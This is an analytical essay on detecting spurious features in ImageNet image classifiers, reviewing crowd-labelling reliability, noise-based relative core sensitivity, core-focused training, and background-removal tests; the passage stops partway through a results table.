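Giving workers some neural features with known answers and counting their mistakes would directly measure how reliable the labels are. How often workers agreed with each other would also be informative. The accounts of the labelling include neither an error rate nor an agreement rate, and they don't summarise the workers' 1-to-5 confidence ratings. They do give the number of workers (205 in 2021 and 137 in 2022).

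Singla and Feizi publicly released the workers' individual answers in anonymous form, and the project's website shows the five votes for each pair. For the Alpine ibex, the two workers who chose "main object" rated their confidence 4 and 3, while the three who outvoted them rated theirs 3, 5 and 5. Anyone could use these records to calculate agreement for all 5,000 pairs.

Without such figures, an invented example can show why they matter. Suppose each of the five workers is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of the workers are, which has the probability

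$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) \approx 0.942.$$

The vote therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 94.2%. If 10% of the 5,000 pairs, or 500, are truly spurious, the workers will correctly label 471 of them, but they will also mislabel 261 of the 4,500 core pairs (5.8%) as spurious. Only about 64% of the pairs labelled spurious will then be correct. More than 99% of the core labels will be correct, because there are so few spurious pairs to mistake for core ones.

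Requiring more votes for "spurious" would give a cleaner list but miss more of the real cases:

| Votes needed for "spurious" | Spurious pairs found (of 500) | Core pairs wrongly included (of 4,500) | Spurious labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 471 | 261 | 64% |
| At least 4 | 369 | 30 | 92% |
| All 5 | 164 | 1 | 99% |

The votes are public, so users of the dataset could apply a stricter rule. Whether they need to depends on how accurate the workers were. If each worker were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, about 93% of the spurious labels would be correct even with the simple majority rule.

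Random guessing would also have favored the spurious label, because two of the form's three answers counted as spurious. If all five workers had guessed at random, a pair would have been labeled spurious 79% of the time. Only 13% of pairs were, so most workers weren't guessing. A few careless workers could still have added some incorrect spurious labels, or removed some correct ones by always clicking "main object".

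### Why five votes may be worth little more than one

Real workers' errors aren't independent, because all five workers saw the same photographs, heatmaps and examples on the form. A heatmap that covers both the ibex and the mountain is likely to confuse all of them. In Singla and Feizi's first trial, the wording of the question misled several workers into marking a dog's limbs as spurious.

The same people also judged many pairs. In 2022, 137 workers gave 19,200 answers, or about 140 each, so one person's misreading of the instructions could affect a lot of votes. (The 2021 paper gives an average of only 5.66 tasks per worker, but that figure seems to count pairs instead of answers. With five answers per pair, the average would be about 28.)

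Suppose we change the invented example so that 80% of the pairs are clear and the rest are misleading. Each worker gets 95% of the clear pairs right but only 20% of the misleading ones. The average worker is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of five is now right only 81% of the time, because most workers make the same mistake on the misleading pairs.

Workers could also reach different verdicts on nearly the same evidence. Neuhaus and colleagues looked at the five neural features that the crowd had judged for the class "groom" and found that four of them respond to almost the same images. The crowd had labelled three of these four spurious and one core. Three of the verdicts were 3–2 and one was 4–1, so the votes were split roughly evenly, with 10 or 12 of the 20 for "spurious", depending on which verdict was 4–1.

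Sometimes a label is in doubt because the question is unclear. Neuhaus and colleagues count a shop front as spurious for "bookshop", which makes sense if the concern is that a classifier will call any shop a bookshop. But workers in the crowd study had to judge whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, and a shop front is part of a shop. Neuhaus and colleagues also call tree trunks and planks "clearly spurious" for "lumbermill", although lumbermills turn trunks into planks. More votes wouldn't settle cases like these, because careful people can disagree about where the object ends.

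### What two researchers found in ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues used researchers instead of a crowd. Their method combines neural features that vary together within a class. One machine-learning researcher looked at ten of these combinations for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The crowd study needed 25,000 answers. The researcher marked 337 combinations as spurious. A second person checked these and rejected 15, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

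The second person knew that the first had marked all 337 of these as spurious, so their agreement on 96% of them is weaker evidence than two separate judgements would have been. The second person didn't review the other 9,663 combinations, so the review could remove false alarms but couldn't find anything the first researcher had missed in the four or five seconds spent on each combination.

The crowd study found about twice as many spurious features (630 in 357 classes). It would be wrong to conclude that half of these were mistakes, because the researchers were looking for something narrower. They wanted *harmful* spurious features, which can trigger the class label by themselves. For a combination to count, it had to pass three tests:

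- an image that a program generated to maximise the combination had to show mainly something other than the class object
- the five training images with the highest values had to show the same thing consistently
- the heatmaps had to lie mostly off the class object.

The crowd judged cues mainly by where the heatmap was. A cue that never triggers the label by itself could therefore count as spurious in the crowd study but fail the researchers' criteria. The two groups also used different robust networks and inspected different numbers of candidates per class, so their totals can't be used to check each other.

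Comparing individual classes is more informative. Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set around 100 of their spurious features, each from a different class. The crowd study had reported no spurious features for 46 of these classes, including "leopard", "koala", "freight car" and "cheeseburger". Even in the other 54 classes, the two groups may have found different features.

If the 100 classes were a fair sample of all classes with spurious features, the crowd study would have detected 54% of such classes, and the true total would be about 660 rather than the 357 it found. This estimate could be far off, because the researchers chose the 100 features themselves and the crowd probably flagged some of its 357 classes by mistake. Still, the crowd study probably missed more than a few classes.

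### How the top five can miss an important cue

The crowd study missed some cues, including the hummingbird feeder, which its network relied on according to Neuhaus and colleagues. To compare the methods on equal terms, they applied theirs to the crowd study's own robust network and again looked at only five candidates per class. Their candidates for "hummingbird" showed a variety of photographs, including ones with feeders. The five neural features that the crowd had judged all showed similar photographs, and none singled out the feeder. Nobody asked the workers about the feeder, so they made no mistake about it.

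The ranking method helps explain this because it ranks features by their average contribution to the logit. For example, a feature for the bird's head might contribute 0.6 in every photograph, while a feature for the feeder contributes 3.0 in 15% of them and nothing in the rest. The head's average is 0.6 and the feeder's is 0.45, so the feeder ranks lower, even though it contributes five times as much as the head in the photographs where it appears. The average therefore favours parts of the object, which are visible in most photographs, over cues that matter a great deal in a few.

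Singla and Feizi's 2021 results fit this explanation. They found at least 19 spurious features at every rank, with the larger numbers at ranks four and five, and acknowledged that a thorough analysis might require more than five features per class.

Near-duplicates also take up places in the top five. For the class "badger", three of the five neural features have the same five top images, so workers gave 15 answers about essentially one pattern. Neuhaus and colleagues compared each candidate's top images with those of the other four candidates for its class, and found that the crowd study's neural features overlapped more than their own combinations did on three measures of image similarity. For "king snake", the five neural features captured almost the same pattern, and the crowd labelled them all core. One of Neuhaus and colleagues' five combinations for that class showed human hands. For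 "English foxhound", two of their combinations showed a white fence, which the crowd study had missed.

But their method has duplicates too. In its worst class, "lumbermill", two pairs of candidates largely repeat each other. As in the crowd study, the candidates can never include a cue that the robust network doesn't use.

Wang and colleagues defend using one network by arguing that the patterns an adversarially trained network overlooks are mainly meaningless ones that people couldn't interpret anyway. They add that such networks seem to rely on spurious features more than others do, so the search is more likely to miss core features than spurious ones. But in the main text of their paper, they say that adversarially trained models have the least bias towards spurious features, which undermines this second argument.

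All these methods also work poorly for cues that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's race or gender, and presumably the lighting of a whole photograph or the type of camera. Crowd workers could answer every question on the form correctly even if the form didn't include such a cue.

### Can people trust the heatmaps and generated images?

Since workers relied mostly on the heatmaps, errors in the heatmaps could lead directly to wrong verdicts. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps for core features often miss part of the core region, and that heatmaps for spurious features can overlap with it. In one of their examples, the mask for the spurious features focuses on the background but also covers much of the object. A worker who saw this as a heatmap could reasonably vote either way. Because of these problems and the lower pass rate of the spurious masks, Singla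 and colleagues stopped using those masks when they compared models.

Neuhaus and colleagues write that earlier attempts to find spurious features with heatmaps and similar explanation methods had "mixed success". One of the studies they cite, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), is titled *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. "Post hoc" means that the explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Someone who already suspects that a classifier uses water can check whether the heatmap covers the water, but an unknown cue is much harder to notice among everything else the heatmap highlights. Neuhaus and colleagues still use heatmaps, and note that such methods work better with robust networks than with ordinary ones.

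The crowd study's second aid was the feature attack, which changes a photograph to increase a neural feature's value. Neuhaus and colleagues object that the attack starts from a photograph that already contains the pattern, so the result often looks similar to the original and adds little information. Their program starts from a plain grey image, so whatever appears in it comes from the network. They also limit the total change to avoid exaggerated pictures. If the result shows a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", that is good evidence of a harmful feature.

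Even when the program starts from a grey image, it searches for whatever increases the feature's value most, which may differ from what normally activates the feature in photographs. The researchers therefore also looked at the training images, which are less likely to be unnatural.

Both aids are harder to interpret if a neural feature responds to several unrelated patterns. A ResNet-50 has only 2,048 neural features for 1,000 classes, so many must be used for more than one class. This is harmless when the classes share the same pattern, as with flowers for "daisy" and "monarch butterfly". But Neuhaus and colleagues report that some neural features are labelled core for one class and spurious for another even though the images for the two classes look quite different.

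Workers judged each class separately, so a label may still be correct when a neural feature responds to different patterns in different classes. If the feature responds to wires in cougar photographs and to something else in boat photographs, "spurious for cougar" may still be right. Labels are less reliable when both patterns occur in the same class. The five top images might show only wires while images further down the list show the other pattern, and the label given for wires would then be wrongly applied to images without any. The consistency studies should catch some of these cases, and the pairs that failed may include them.

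### A stricter way to use crowd workers

The same research group used much stricter quality control in a later paper, *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022). For 15 ImageNet classes, such as "snorkel" and "hockey puck", the crowd had labelled all five neural features spurious, leaving no core feature to show where the object was. The group therefore asked Mechanical Turk workers to outline the objects by hand in 19,097 training images and 750 validation images.

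Workers first had to pass an exam in which they outlined one object from each class. The researchers compared each outlined region $A$ with a reference region $B$ using intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, the total area is 120 pixels and the score is 80/120, or 0.67, just above the pass mark of 0.65. Moayeri and colleagues point out that Pascal VOC, a well-known object detection benchmark, counts anything above 0.5 as a success.

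Workers who passed the exam received the answers and advice on common errors. During the main task, the researchers included images for which they already had good outlines. These attention checks made up 10% of the validation work and 5% of the training work, and workers' average score on them was 0.76. The researchers used the errors to update their advice for each class. They also removed workers with very poor scores and had others redo their images. Workers earned an estimated $12 to $16 an hour plus bonuses, compared with about $8 an hour in the core-or-spurious study.

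Every validation image received five outlines, and a pixel counted as part of the object if most workers had included it. The great majority of outlines closely matched the combined result. A small minority hardly overlapped with it, which suggests that some workers had outlined the wrong thing. With only one outline per image, those errors would have entered the dataset uncorrected.

By comparison, the accounts of the core-or-spurious study describe no exam and no questions with known answers. Outlining a hockey puck is more clear-cut than deciding whether a shop front belongs to a bookshop, so good outlines don't show that the crowd's verdicts were good. But the same kind of check would work for verdicts if the researchers agreed on answers for a few dozen class-feature pairs, including some difficult ones, and mixed them in with the rest. The workers' accuracy on those pairs would replace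 the assumed 80% with a measured figure, and their shared mistakes would show how far from independent their errors are.

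## What does adding noise to part of an image reveal?

Even with rough masks, researchers can add noise to one region of a photograph, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the classifier still gives the right answer. Singla and colleagues reason that noise in a region the classifier doesn't use should have no effect. So if accuracy falls when they add noise to the water around a duck, the classifier was using the water.

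If accuracy doesn't change, that doesn't show that the classifier ignores the water. It may use the water but be able to manage with the bird alone, or the noise may have been too mild to hide the water. Inferring reliance on the water from a drop in accuracy also assumes that noise only removes information. If the noise adds something that the classifier reacts to, accuracy can fall even if the classifier didn't use the original content.

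### Why noise instead of a black patch?

Singla and Feizi hid regions of an image by adding Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount and resembles the grain from a camera sensor. Painting a region black would be easier, but networks trained on ImageNet have not learned to handle photographs with black patches, so a drop in accuracy might come from the unfamiliar patch instead of the loss of the water. Noise also leaves the content recognisable, which helps when the masks are inaccurate. If a water mask also covers the duck's tail, noise only makes the tail grainy, while a black patch would remove it.

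For an image $x$ and a soft mask $m$, the altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m).$$

Here $z$ contains a random number for every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying position by position. The constant $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $\sigma = 0.25$ typically changes a pixel by about 0.25 where the mask is 1, by about 0.05 where it is 0.2, and not at all where it is 0. Singla and Feizi used 0.25 for most of their tests because people can still see what is in the picture, so the noise shouldn't make the correct class harder to identify.

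### The drake and other classes in 2021

The most striking result was for the class "drake", which a standard ResNet-50 labelled with 95.4% accuracy. Adding noise to either of the two spurious features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for any of the three core features, such as the bird's head.

This comparison understates the losses for the core features, because their masks let in less noise overall. Singla and Feizi measured the total change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it averaged 47 and 55 for the two spurious features of "drake" but only 29 to 37 for the core ones. When they increased $\sigma$ for the core features until the totals were similar, the core losses rose to between 7.7 and 16.9 points, still far below 41.5.

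They made the same adjustment in other classes and reported similar trends, but their figures are more mixed. In four of the 15 classes they show, noise on the core feature then lowered accuracy more than noise on the spurious one. For "house finch", the drop from noise on the core feature rose from 3.1 to 60.0 points, compared with 24.6 for the spurious feature. Region size affects both comparisons. Equal $\sigma$ puts more total noise into a larger region, while equal totals require stronger noise in a smaller region, which hides its content better. The class "band aid" largely avoids this problem because the totals for the two features shown were already close at $\sigma = 0.25$. Noise on the core feature lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and noise on the spurious one lowered it by 43.1.

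Of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, Singla and Feizi found 34 in which noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20% (apparently percentage points) more than noise on some core feature. A class needs only one such pair of features to count. If a classifier relied heavily on a duck's head, moderately on water and hardly at all on the duck's feet, "drake" could count because noise on the water lowered accuracy more than noise on the feet. So there may be fewer than 34 classes in which the surroundings mattered more than the object.

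To compare whole models, they combined each image's masks into one core mask and one spurious mask by taking the highest value at each pixel. They then measured core accuracy, which is accuracy with noise on the spurious regions, and spurious accuracy, which is accuracy with noise on the core regions. Each measure is named after the part of the image that stays intact. A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

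Singla and Feizi tested four models (ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7). At every noise level, the models lost similar amounts of accuracy whether the noise was added to core or spurious regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that none of the models distinguished much between the two. They found this unsurprising, since ordinary training rewards the right label regardless of which part of the image the network used.

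### Why did the 2022 study change the measures?

Singla and colleagues later identified three problems with these definitions. First, the two accuracies came from different photographs, because core accuracy required a spurious mask and spurious accuracy required a core mask. In the full dataset, 357 classes have a spurious feature and 985 have a core one, so the two accuracies would describe largely different classes. Second, the spurious masks were less reliable, as the crowd's consistency check had shown. Third, the masks could overlap. If a "spurious" mask covers half the duck, noise added there will also disrupt the duck, and the two accuracies will fall by similar amounts even for a classifier that ignores water. The similar losses in 2021 are therefore weak evidence that the four models treated both kinds of region alike.

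The new version uses only core masks. For every test photograph that has one, it adds noise outside the core region to measure core accuracy, and inside it to measure spurious accuracy. Both figures now come from the same photographs, and the two regions hardly overlap. The noise level is always $\sigma = 0.25$.

The core masks often miss part of the object, so Singla and colleagues first enlarge them by dilation. They give each pixel of the mask the highest value in the 5 × 5 square around it, and repeat this 15 times. Each round extends the mask by two pixels, so it grows by 30 pixels in every direction, in images 224 pixels wide.

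With that much dilation, the water next to an otter counts as part of the core region. A classifier that relied on ripples around the otter would lose accuracy when noise covered the "core", so it would seem to be using the otter itself. The new version also leaves out the 15 classes without any core feature, which are among the classes where shortcuts seem most likely.

### Relative core sensitivity

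The gap between core and spurious accuracy is hard to compare across models. A classifier that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy wherever the noise is, so its gap is small even if it relies entirely on the object. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise. They adapted this idea from Moayeri and colleagues, who used it to compare noise on whole objects with noise on backgrounds.

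Let $A_C$ be core accuracy, $A_S$ spurious accuracy and $\bar a$ their mean. If the mean stays fixed, $A_C$ can rise only if $A_S$ falls by the same amount. The gap is largest when one of them reaches its limit:

- If $\bar a$ is at least 0.5, $A_C$ can rise to 1. Then $A_S = 2\bar a - 1$, and the gap is $2(1 - \bar a)$.
- If $\bar a$ is at most 0.5, $A_S$ can fall to 0. Then $A_C = 2\bar a$, and the gap is $2\bar a$.

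The largest possible gap is the smaller of these two values, so relative core sensitivity (RCS) is

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{A_C - A_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The RCS runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that noise outside the core region lowers accuracy more than noise on it. Suppose one model has a core accuracy of 95% and a spurious accuracy of 85%. The mean is 90%, so the largest possible gap is 20 points and the RCS is 10/20 = 0.50. A second model with accuracies of 60% and 50% has the same 10-point gap, but its mean is 55%, so the largest possible gap is 90 points and the RCS is 10/90 = 0.11.

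### What 42 models showed

Singla and colleagues calculated these scores for 42 models available by 2022. Twenty-two were convolutional networks like ResNet-50, which slide small filters across the image, and 20 were vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and combine information from all of them. The average RCS was 0.41 for the convolutional networks and 0.23 for the transformers, and the researchers concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features.

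Two CLIP transformers had the lowest scores, 0.14 and 0.12. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and they can classify a photograph "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing it with captions that contain the class names. Singla and colleagues suggest that the text may add spurious associations. But the comparison is uneven, because the other models had already trained on the test photographs and their labels.

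A few of the published results show how the score behaves:

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Points lost, noise outside core | Points lost, noise on core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 92.22% | 7.75 | 34.64 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 87.62% | 5.07 | 12.95 | 0.18 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 93.58% | 0.46 | 4.36 | 0.22 |
| ViT-T/16 (small transformer) | 61.06% | 24.25 | 49.33 | 0.52 |
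| CLIP ViT-B/32 (zero-shot transformer) | 73.08% | 7.67 | 17.25 | 0.12 |

According to RCS, ViT-B/32 relies on spurious features much more than ResNet-50 does, but it lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 when noise was added outside the core region. Its RCS is low because noise on the object hardly reduced its accuracy either. The paper's appendix also illustrates 23 spurious background features and gives the accuracy lost to noise on each one. ResNet-50 lost more than ViT-B/32 on all 23. The small transformer ViT-T/16 lost more accuracy to noise outside the core region than any other model in the study, yet it has the fourth-highest RCS of the 42.

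RCS therefore measures how much more a model depends on the core region than on the rest of the image, after adjusting for noise tolerance. It doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose without that surrounding region. The two can differ widely, and the second is closer to what most people would mean by "relies on spurious features".

The adjustment is also questionable because it assumes that a model could reach 100% core accuracy, even if it scores only 73% on photographs without noise. One could instead measure both losses from the model's own accuracy without noise and divide their difference by their sum. On the published figures, that gives 0.63 for ResNet-50, 0.44 for ViT-B/32, 0.38 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.81 for Swin-S. Convolutional networks still mostly score higher, but Swin-S moves from well below ResNet-50 to well above it. However, this alternative is unstable when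 the losses are tiny and can exceed 1 when noise improves accuracy. The overall difference between the two families seems to hold up fairly well under this alternative, but the ranking of individual models does not.

Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, although the researchers had expected it to make networks more reliable. Moayeri and colleagues had found an effect in the same direction. In the 2022 figures, though, the decline comes entirely from the two networks trained against stronger attacks, which average 0.31. The two trained against weaker attacks average 0.45, about the same as ordinary ResNets.

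Another finding doesn't depend on RCS. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differ by only 0.37 points in accuracy on undamaged photographs, but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. As with the two otter classifiers, accuracy on undamaged photographs doesn't show how differently the models respond when part of the image changes.

### Would another noise level give another answer?

Singla and Feizi's 2021 results show how much can depend on $\sigma$. Their network correctly labelled every noise-free image in the classes "ostrich" and "triumphal arch". With noise on the spurious regions at $\sigma = 2.0$, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost no ostriches. They take this as evidence that two classes with the same ordinary accuracy can differ greatly in core accuracy. But $\sigma = 2.0$ is twice the full range from black to white, and soft masks have low but nonzero values well beyond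 the region they are meant to mark. Where the mask is only 0.2, the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.4. Some of the difference may therefore come from how well the network recognises arches and ostriches when there is noise on the object itself.

Moayeri and colleagues studied the effect of noise level more systematically. They used RIVAL10, their hand-outlined collection of photographs in ten classes, and fitted a new final layer to each network so that all were over 90% accurate. They tested seven noise levels from $\sigma = 30/255$ to $210/255$ (about 0.12 to 0.82), with ten random draws per photograph and region at each level. As the noise increased, relative sensitivity to the object stayed mostly stable in ResNets but rose in transformers. At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had lower relative sensitivity than ResNets.

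The 42-model study used only $\sigma = 0.25$, which is close to the second-lowest of those seven levels. Its low average for transformers could therefore shrink or even reverse with stronger noise. This is only a possibility, because the two studies differ in their masks, classes and models, but testing a few more noise levels on the same 42 models would show whether it happens.

### Training a network to rely on core features

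Singla and colleagues also used the masks to train new networks. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images. Their method, Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), minimises the average error on images with noise outside the core regions:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big).$$

Here $c$ is the core mask, $y$ the correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the error. The noise $z$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. If no core mask is available, setting $c$ to 1 everywhere removes the noise and gives ordinary training.

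Averaging over all possible noise would take too long, so the program draws one random noise sample for each image. Networks trained only on noisy images became less accurate on normal ones, so the program also leaves the noise out of randomly chosen batches.

The second part of the method is a penalty on the gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each pixel changed slightly:

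$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}} = \big\|(1-c) \odot \nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big\|^2.$$

The penalty is large when small changes outside the core region strongly affect the error, so reducing it should make the network less sensitive to the surroundings. It works without noise and can be used alongside the noisy training.

The researchers trained ResNet-50s on the training part of Salient ImageNet-1M, four times with each method. The averages were:

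| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.624 |
| Noise outside core | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.759 |

Using both parts raised core accuracy by almost 12 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Unlike most of the 42 earlier models, these networks had not seen the test photographs in training, so their absolute scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table. The researchers wanted to show that the approach was feasible and left out common techniques such as random cropping, which would have complicated using ready-made masks.

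The main weakness is that training and testing used the same kind of mask and noise. The masks came from the same robust network, although the researchers dilated them only for the test. The trained networks may simply have learned to handle images with noise around the object.

Networks trained with this noise could even have learned a new shortcut. In training, the noise always surrounds the core region, so looking where the image is clean is a useful rule. This rule leads the network to the object in the core accuracy test and to the background in the spurious accuracy test, where the noise covers the object, so spurious accuracy falls. Both scores would improve even if the network still relied just as much on water in a normal photograph. The gradient penalty alone can't produce this shortcut, because it involves no noise, but when used alone it raised core accuracy by only 2.35 points,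 which is close to the variation between runs.

A better test would remove or change the cue without using noise. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, using pictures of skin lesions. Half of the harmless lesions appear with a colourful patch, so a network can learn that a patch means "harmless". They trained small networks with random noise on the patch, as in the first part of CoRM, and tested them on unaltered pictures. The lowest accuracy in any of three groups (harmless lesions with a patch, harmless lesions without one, and cancers) was 55.2% after training with random noise and 55.9% after ordinary training.

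Random noise did help on photographs of plant leaves. Heo and colleagues added it to the background during training, then replaced the background with a uniform colour for the test. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 54.8% to 64.5%. So random noise can reduce reliance on a real cue, but not reliably. These experiments left out the gradient penalty, so they don't test the full method.

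Heo and colleagues got better results by searching for the noise that most increased the error, as in adversarial training, but only within the irrelevant region. This raised the lowest accuracy on skin lesions to 64.4%, and adding a gradient penalty raised it to 67.5%. On six classes from Salient ImageNet, the same combination increased RCS from 0.479 to 0.650, while accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6%. The RCS result has the same limitation as CoRM's, because the models were trained with noise and RCS also tests them with noise.

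### What random noise fails to hide

Heo and colleagues also use a small mathematical example to show why random noise can fail. Suppose a model has to predict a number $y$. It has $D$ irrelevant inputs that all happen to equal $y$ in the training data, and one relevant input that equals $y$ plus a small error with variance $1/K$. After training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs, a linear model gives the relevant input the weight

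$$\frac{K}{K+D}$$

and the irrelevant inputs share the rest. If $K = 10$ and there are 10 irrelevant inputs, the relevant one gets half of the weight. If there are 990, it gets 1%. Each irrelevant input is noisy, but the noise cancels out when the model averages many of them.

Noise added independently to each pixel mostly averages out over a large area. If 10,000 pixels show water and each gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the noise in their average colour has a standard deviation of only $0.25/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.0025$. A classifier that relied on fine ripples would fail the noise test, but one that relied on a large blue area could pass it. High core accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores the surroundings.

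A drop in accuracy can also mislead, because Singla and Feizi's objection to black patches applies to noise too. A photograph with a sharp duck in grainy water is less strange than one with a black hole, but it is still unlike most training images. Noise outside the core also made four of the 42 models more accurate, including EfficientNet-B4, which rose from 87.18% to 91.16%. Noise must therefore do more than remove useful cues, and it may hide distracting objects.

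The results of a noise test can be checked by altering the same region in a different way. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced whole backgrounds with grey, performance fell most in adversarially trained ResNets and in networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from images without labels. These two groups also had the lowest relative sensitivity to the object in the study's noise test. Grey backgrounds are unusual too, but it would be a coincidence if two such different alterations singled out the same networks for reasons unrelated to the background.

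Even if a drop does come from the loss of the water, the test can't show whether water alone would make a classifier answer "drake", because every noisy photograph of a drake still contains the bird. It shows only whether disturbing the water makes the classifier miss the bird. In the vocabulary of Neuhaus and colleagues, the water may be a spurious feature without being a harmful one.

Singla and colleagues come somewhat closer to answering this question with an analysis that uses no noise. For each of 324 classes, they compared the images that their robust ResNet-50 wrongly assigned to the class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher values for the class's spurious features and lower values for its core features. The reverse was true in 17 classes. In one example, the network labelled a fireboat "airship", apparently because of the cloudy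 sky. These results suggest that spurious features contribute to wrong labels, at least in this network. But the fireboat was still in the picture, and its shape may also have contributed to the label.

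## Do models still name an object after it has been removed?

In all the noise tests, the duck stays in the picture, so a correct prediction may come from the duck, the water or both. Cutting the object out and testing the network on the rest of the image gives a clearer result. If the network still predicts "drake", it must have used something other than the duck.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced a large set of such pictures made from ImageNet. The collection, ImageNet-9, groups photographs from 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs in each. A public test, the Backgrounds Challenge, also uses it.

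### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

ImageNet includes a bounding box, a rectangle around the object, for many of its photographs. To remove an object, Xiao and colleagues covered its box with black or with repeated strips of the surrounding background. To move an object to another background, they traced its outline with a program called GrabCut. They also checked the test pictures by hand and discarded bad cuts and pictures in which a second object of the class was still visible.

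These are the results for two ResNet-50s, one trained only on the nine broad classes and one on all of ImageNet:

| What the picture contains | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| The object on another background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| The object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only, with the box filled by strips | 43.6% | 17.8% |

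Guessing at random among the nine classes would be right 11.1% of the time. With the object removed, the network trained on nine classes was right almost four times as often, while the ImageNet network did only slightly better than guessing. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Training on finer classes narrowed the accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds by only 2.3 percentage points, and more training data barely narrowed it.

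The second row is a control, because the new background still suggests the right class. Even so, both networks lost accuracy there, probably in part because of rough edges and other traces of editing. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance on the background as the difference between the second and third rows, which is 14.3 points for the first network and 6.0 for the second.

They also found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This much higher figure is a worst case, because the search tries many backgrounds on each object. The most misleading insect background made the nine-class ResNet-50 predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects, and most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

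They also report that networks *need* the background for about 35% of images, classifying the whole photograph correctly but failing when the object is on a random background. This figure is probably too high. The network used for this estimate had less training data and scored 86.0% on whole photographs, 73.8% on backgrounds from the same class and 53.6% on random ones. More than a third of the total drop in accuracy therefore occurred with backgrounds that still matched the object.

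The size and shape of the removed region can also reveal what the object was. Xiao and colleagues trained one network only on objects against plain black, so it had never seen a real background. It still scored about 23% on pictures with no object, presumably because the size and proportions of the filled box hint at the missing object. A black silhouette may reveal more than a box. The nine-class ResNet-50 scored 55.8% when a black silhouette replaced the object and 34.0% when a black box did, though a silhouette also leaves more of the background visible.

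Training on objects with random backgrounds cut accuracy on background-only pictures to about 15%. Accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose from 53.6% to 71.5%, but accuracy on whole photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. More accurate ImageNet-trained networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also handled misleading backgrounds better. All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier.

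### Removing the puck from the ice rink

Broad classes like "dog" and "vehicle" don't have one typical setting. The 15 classes of Hard ImageNet mostly do. They are the ones for which the crowd workers had labelled all five inspected neural features spurious:

- dog sled, ski, snorkel, swimming cap, hockey puck, volleyball and baseball player
- balance beam and horizontal bar
- sunglasses, miniskirt and seat belt
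- howler monkey, patio and the space bar of a keyboard.

For "dog sled", for example, the five features respond to dogs and trees.

Moayeri and colleagues used the workers' hand-drawn outlines to remove the object in three ways. Each leaves something different behind:

- Painting the object's own pixels grey leaves a silhouette, and a grey ski is still shaped like a ski.
- Painting the whole bounding box grey hides the shape, but still shows roughly how big the object was and where. It also covers some of the background.
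- Filling the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture avoids the grey block. But it leaves seams, and it can add more of the spurious cue, such as extra snow where the skis were.

For comparison, they did the same with RIVAL10, whose ten classes (bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck) are more typical of image classification. Its photographs come from 20 ImageNet classes, so networks trained on ImageNet can label them without further training.

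They first tested DeiT, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, and let it choose from all 1,000 labels. It still named the missing object in more than half of the Hard ImageNet pictures under each of the three removals. That is several times its rate on the RIVAL10 photographs, and guessing would be right once in 1,000 pictures. Four other networks showed a similar contrast:

| Network | Hard ImageNet, untouched | Grey object | Grey box | Filled box | RIVAL10 photographs, untouched | RIVAL10 photographs, filled box |
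|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 80.6% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 87.0% | 18.5% |
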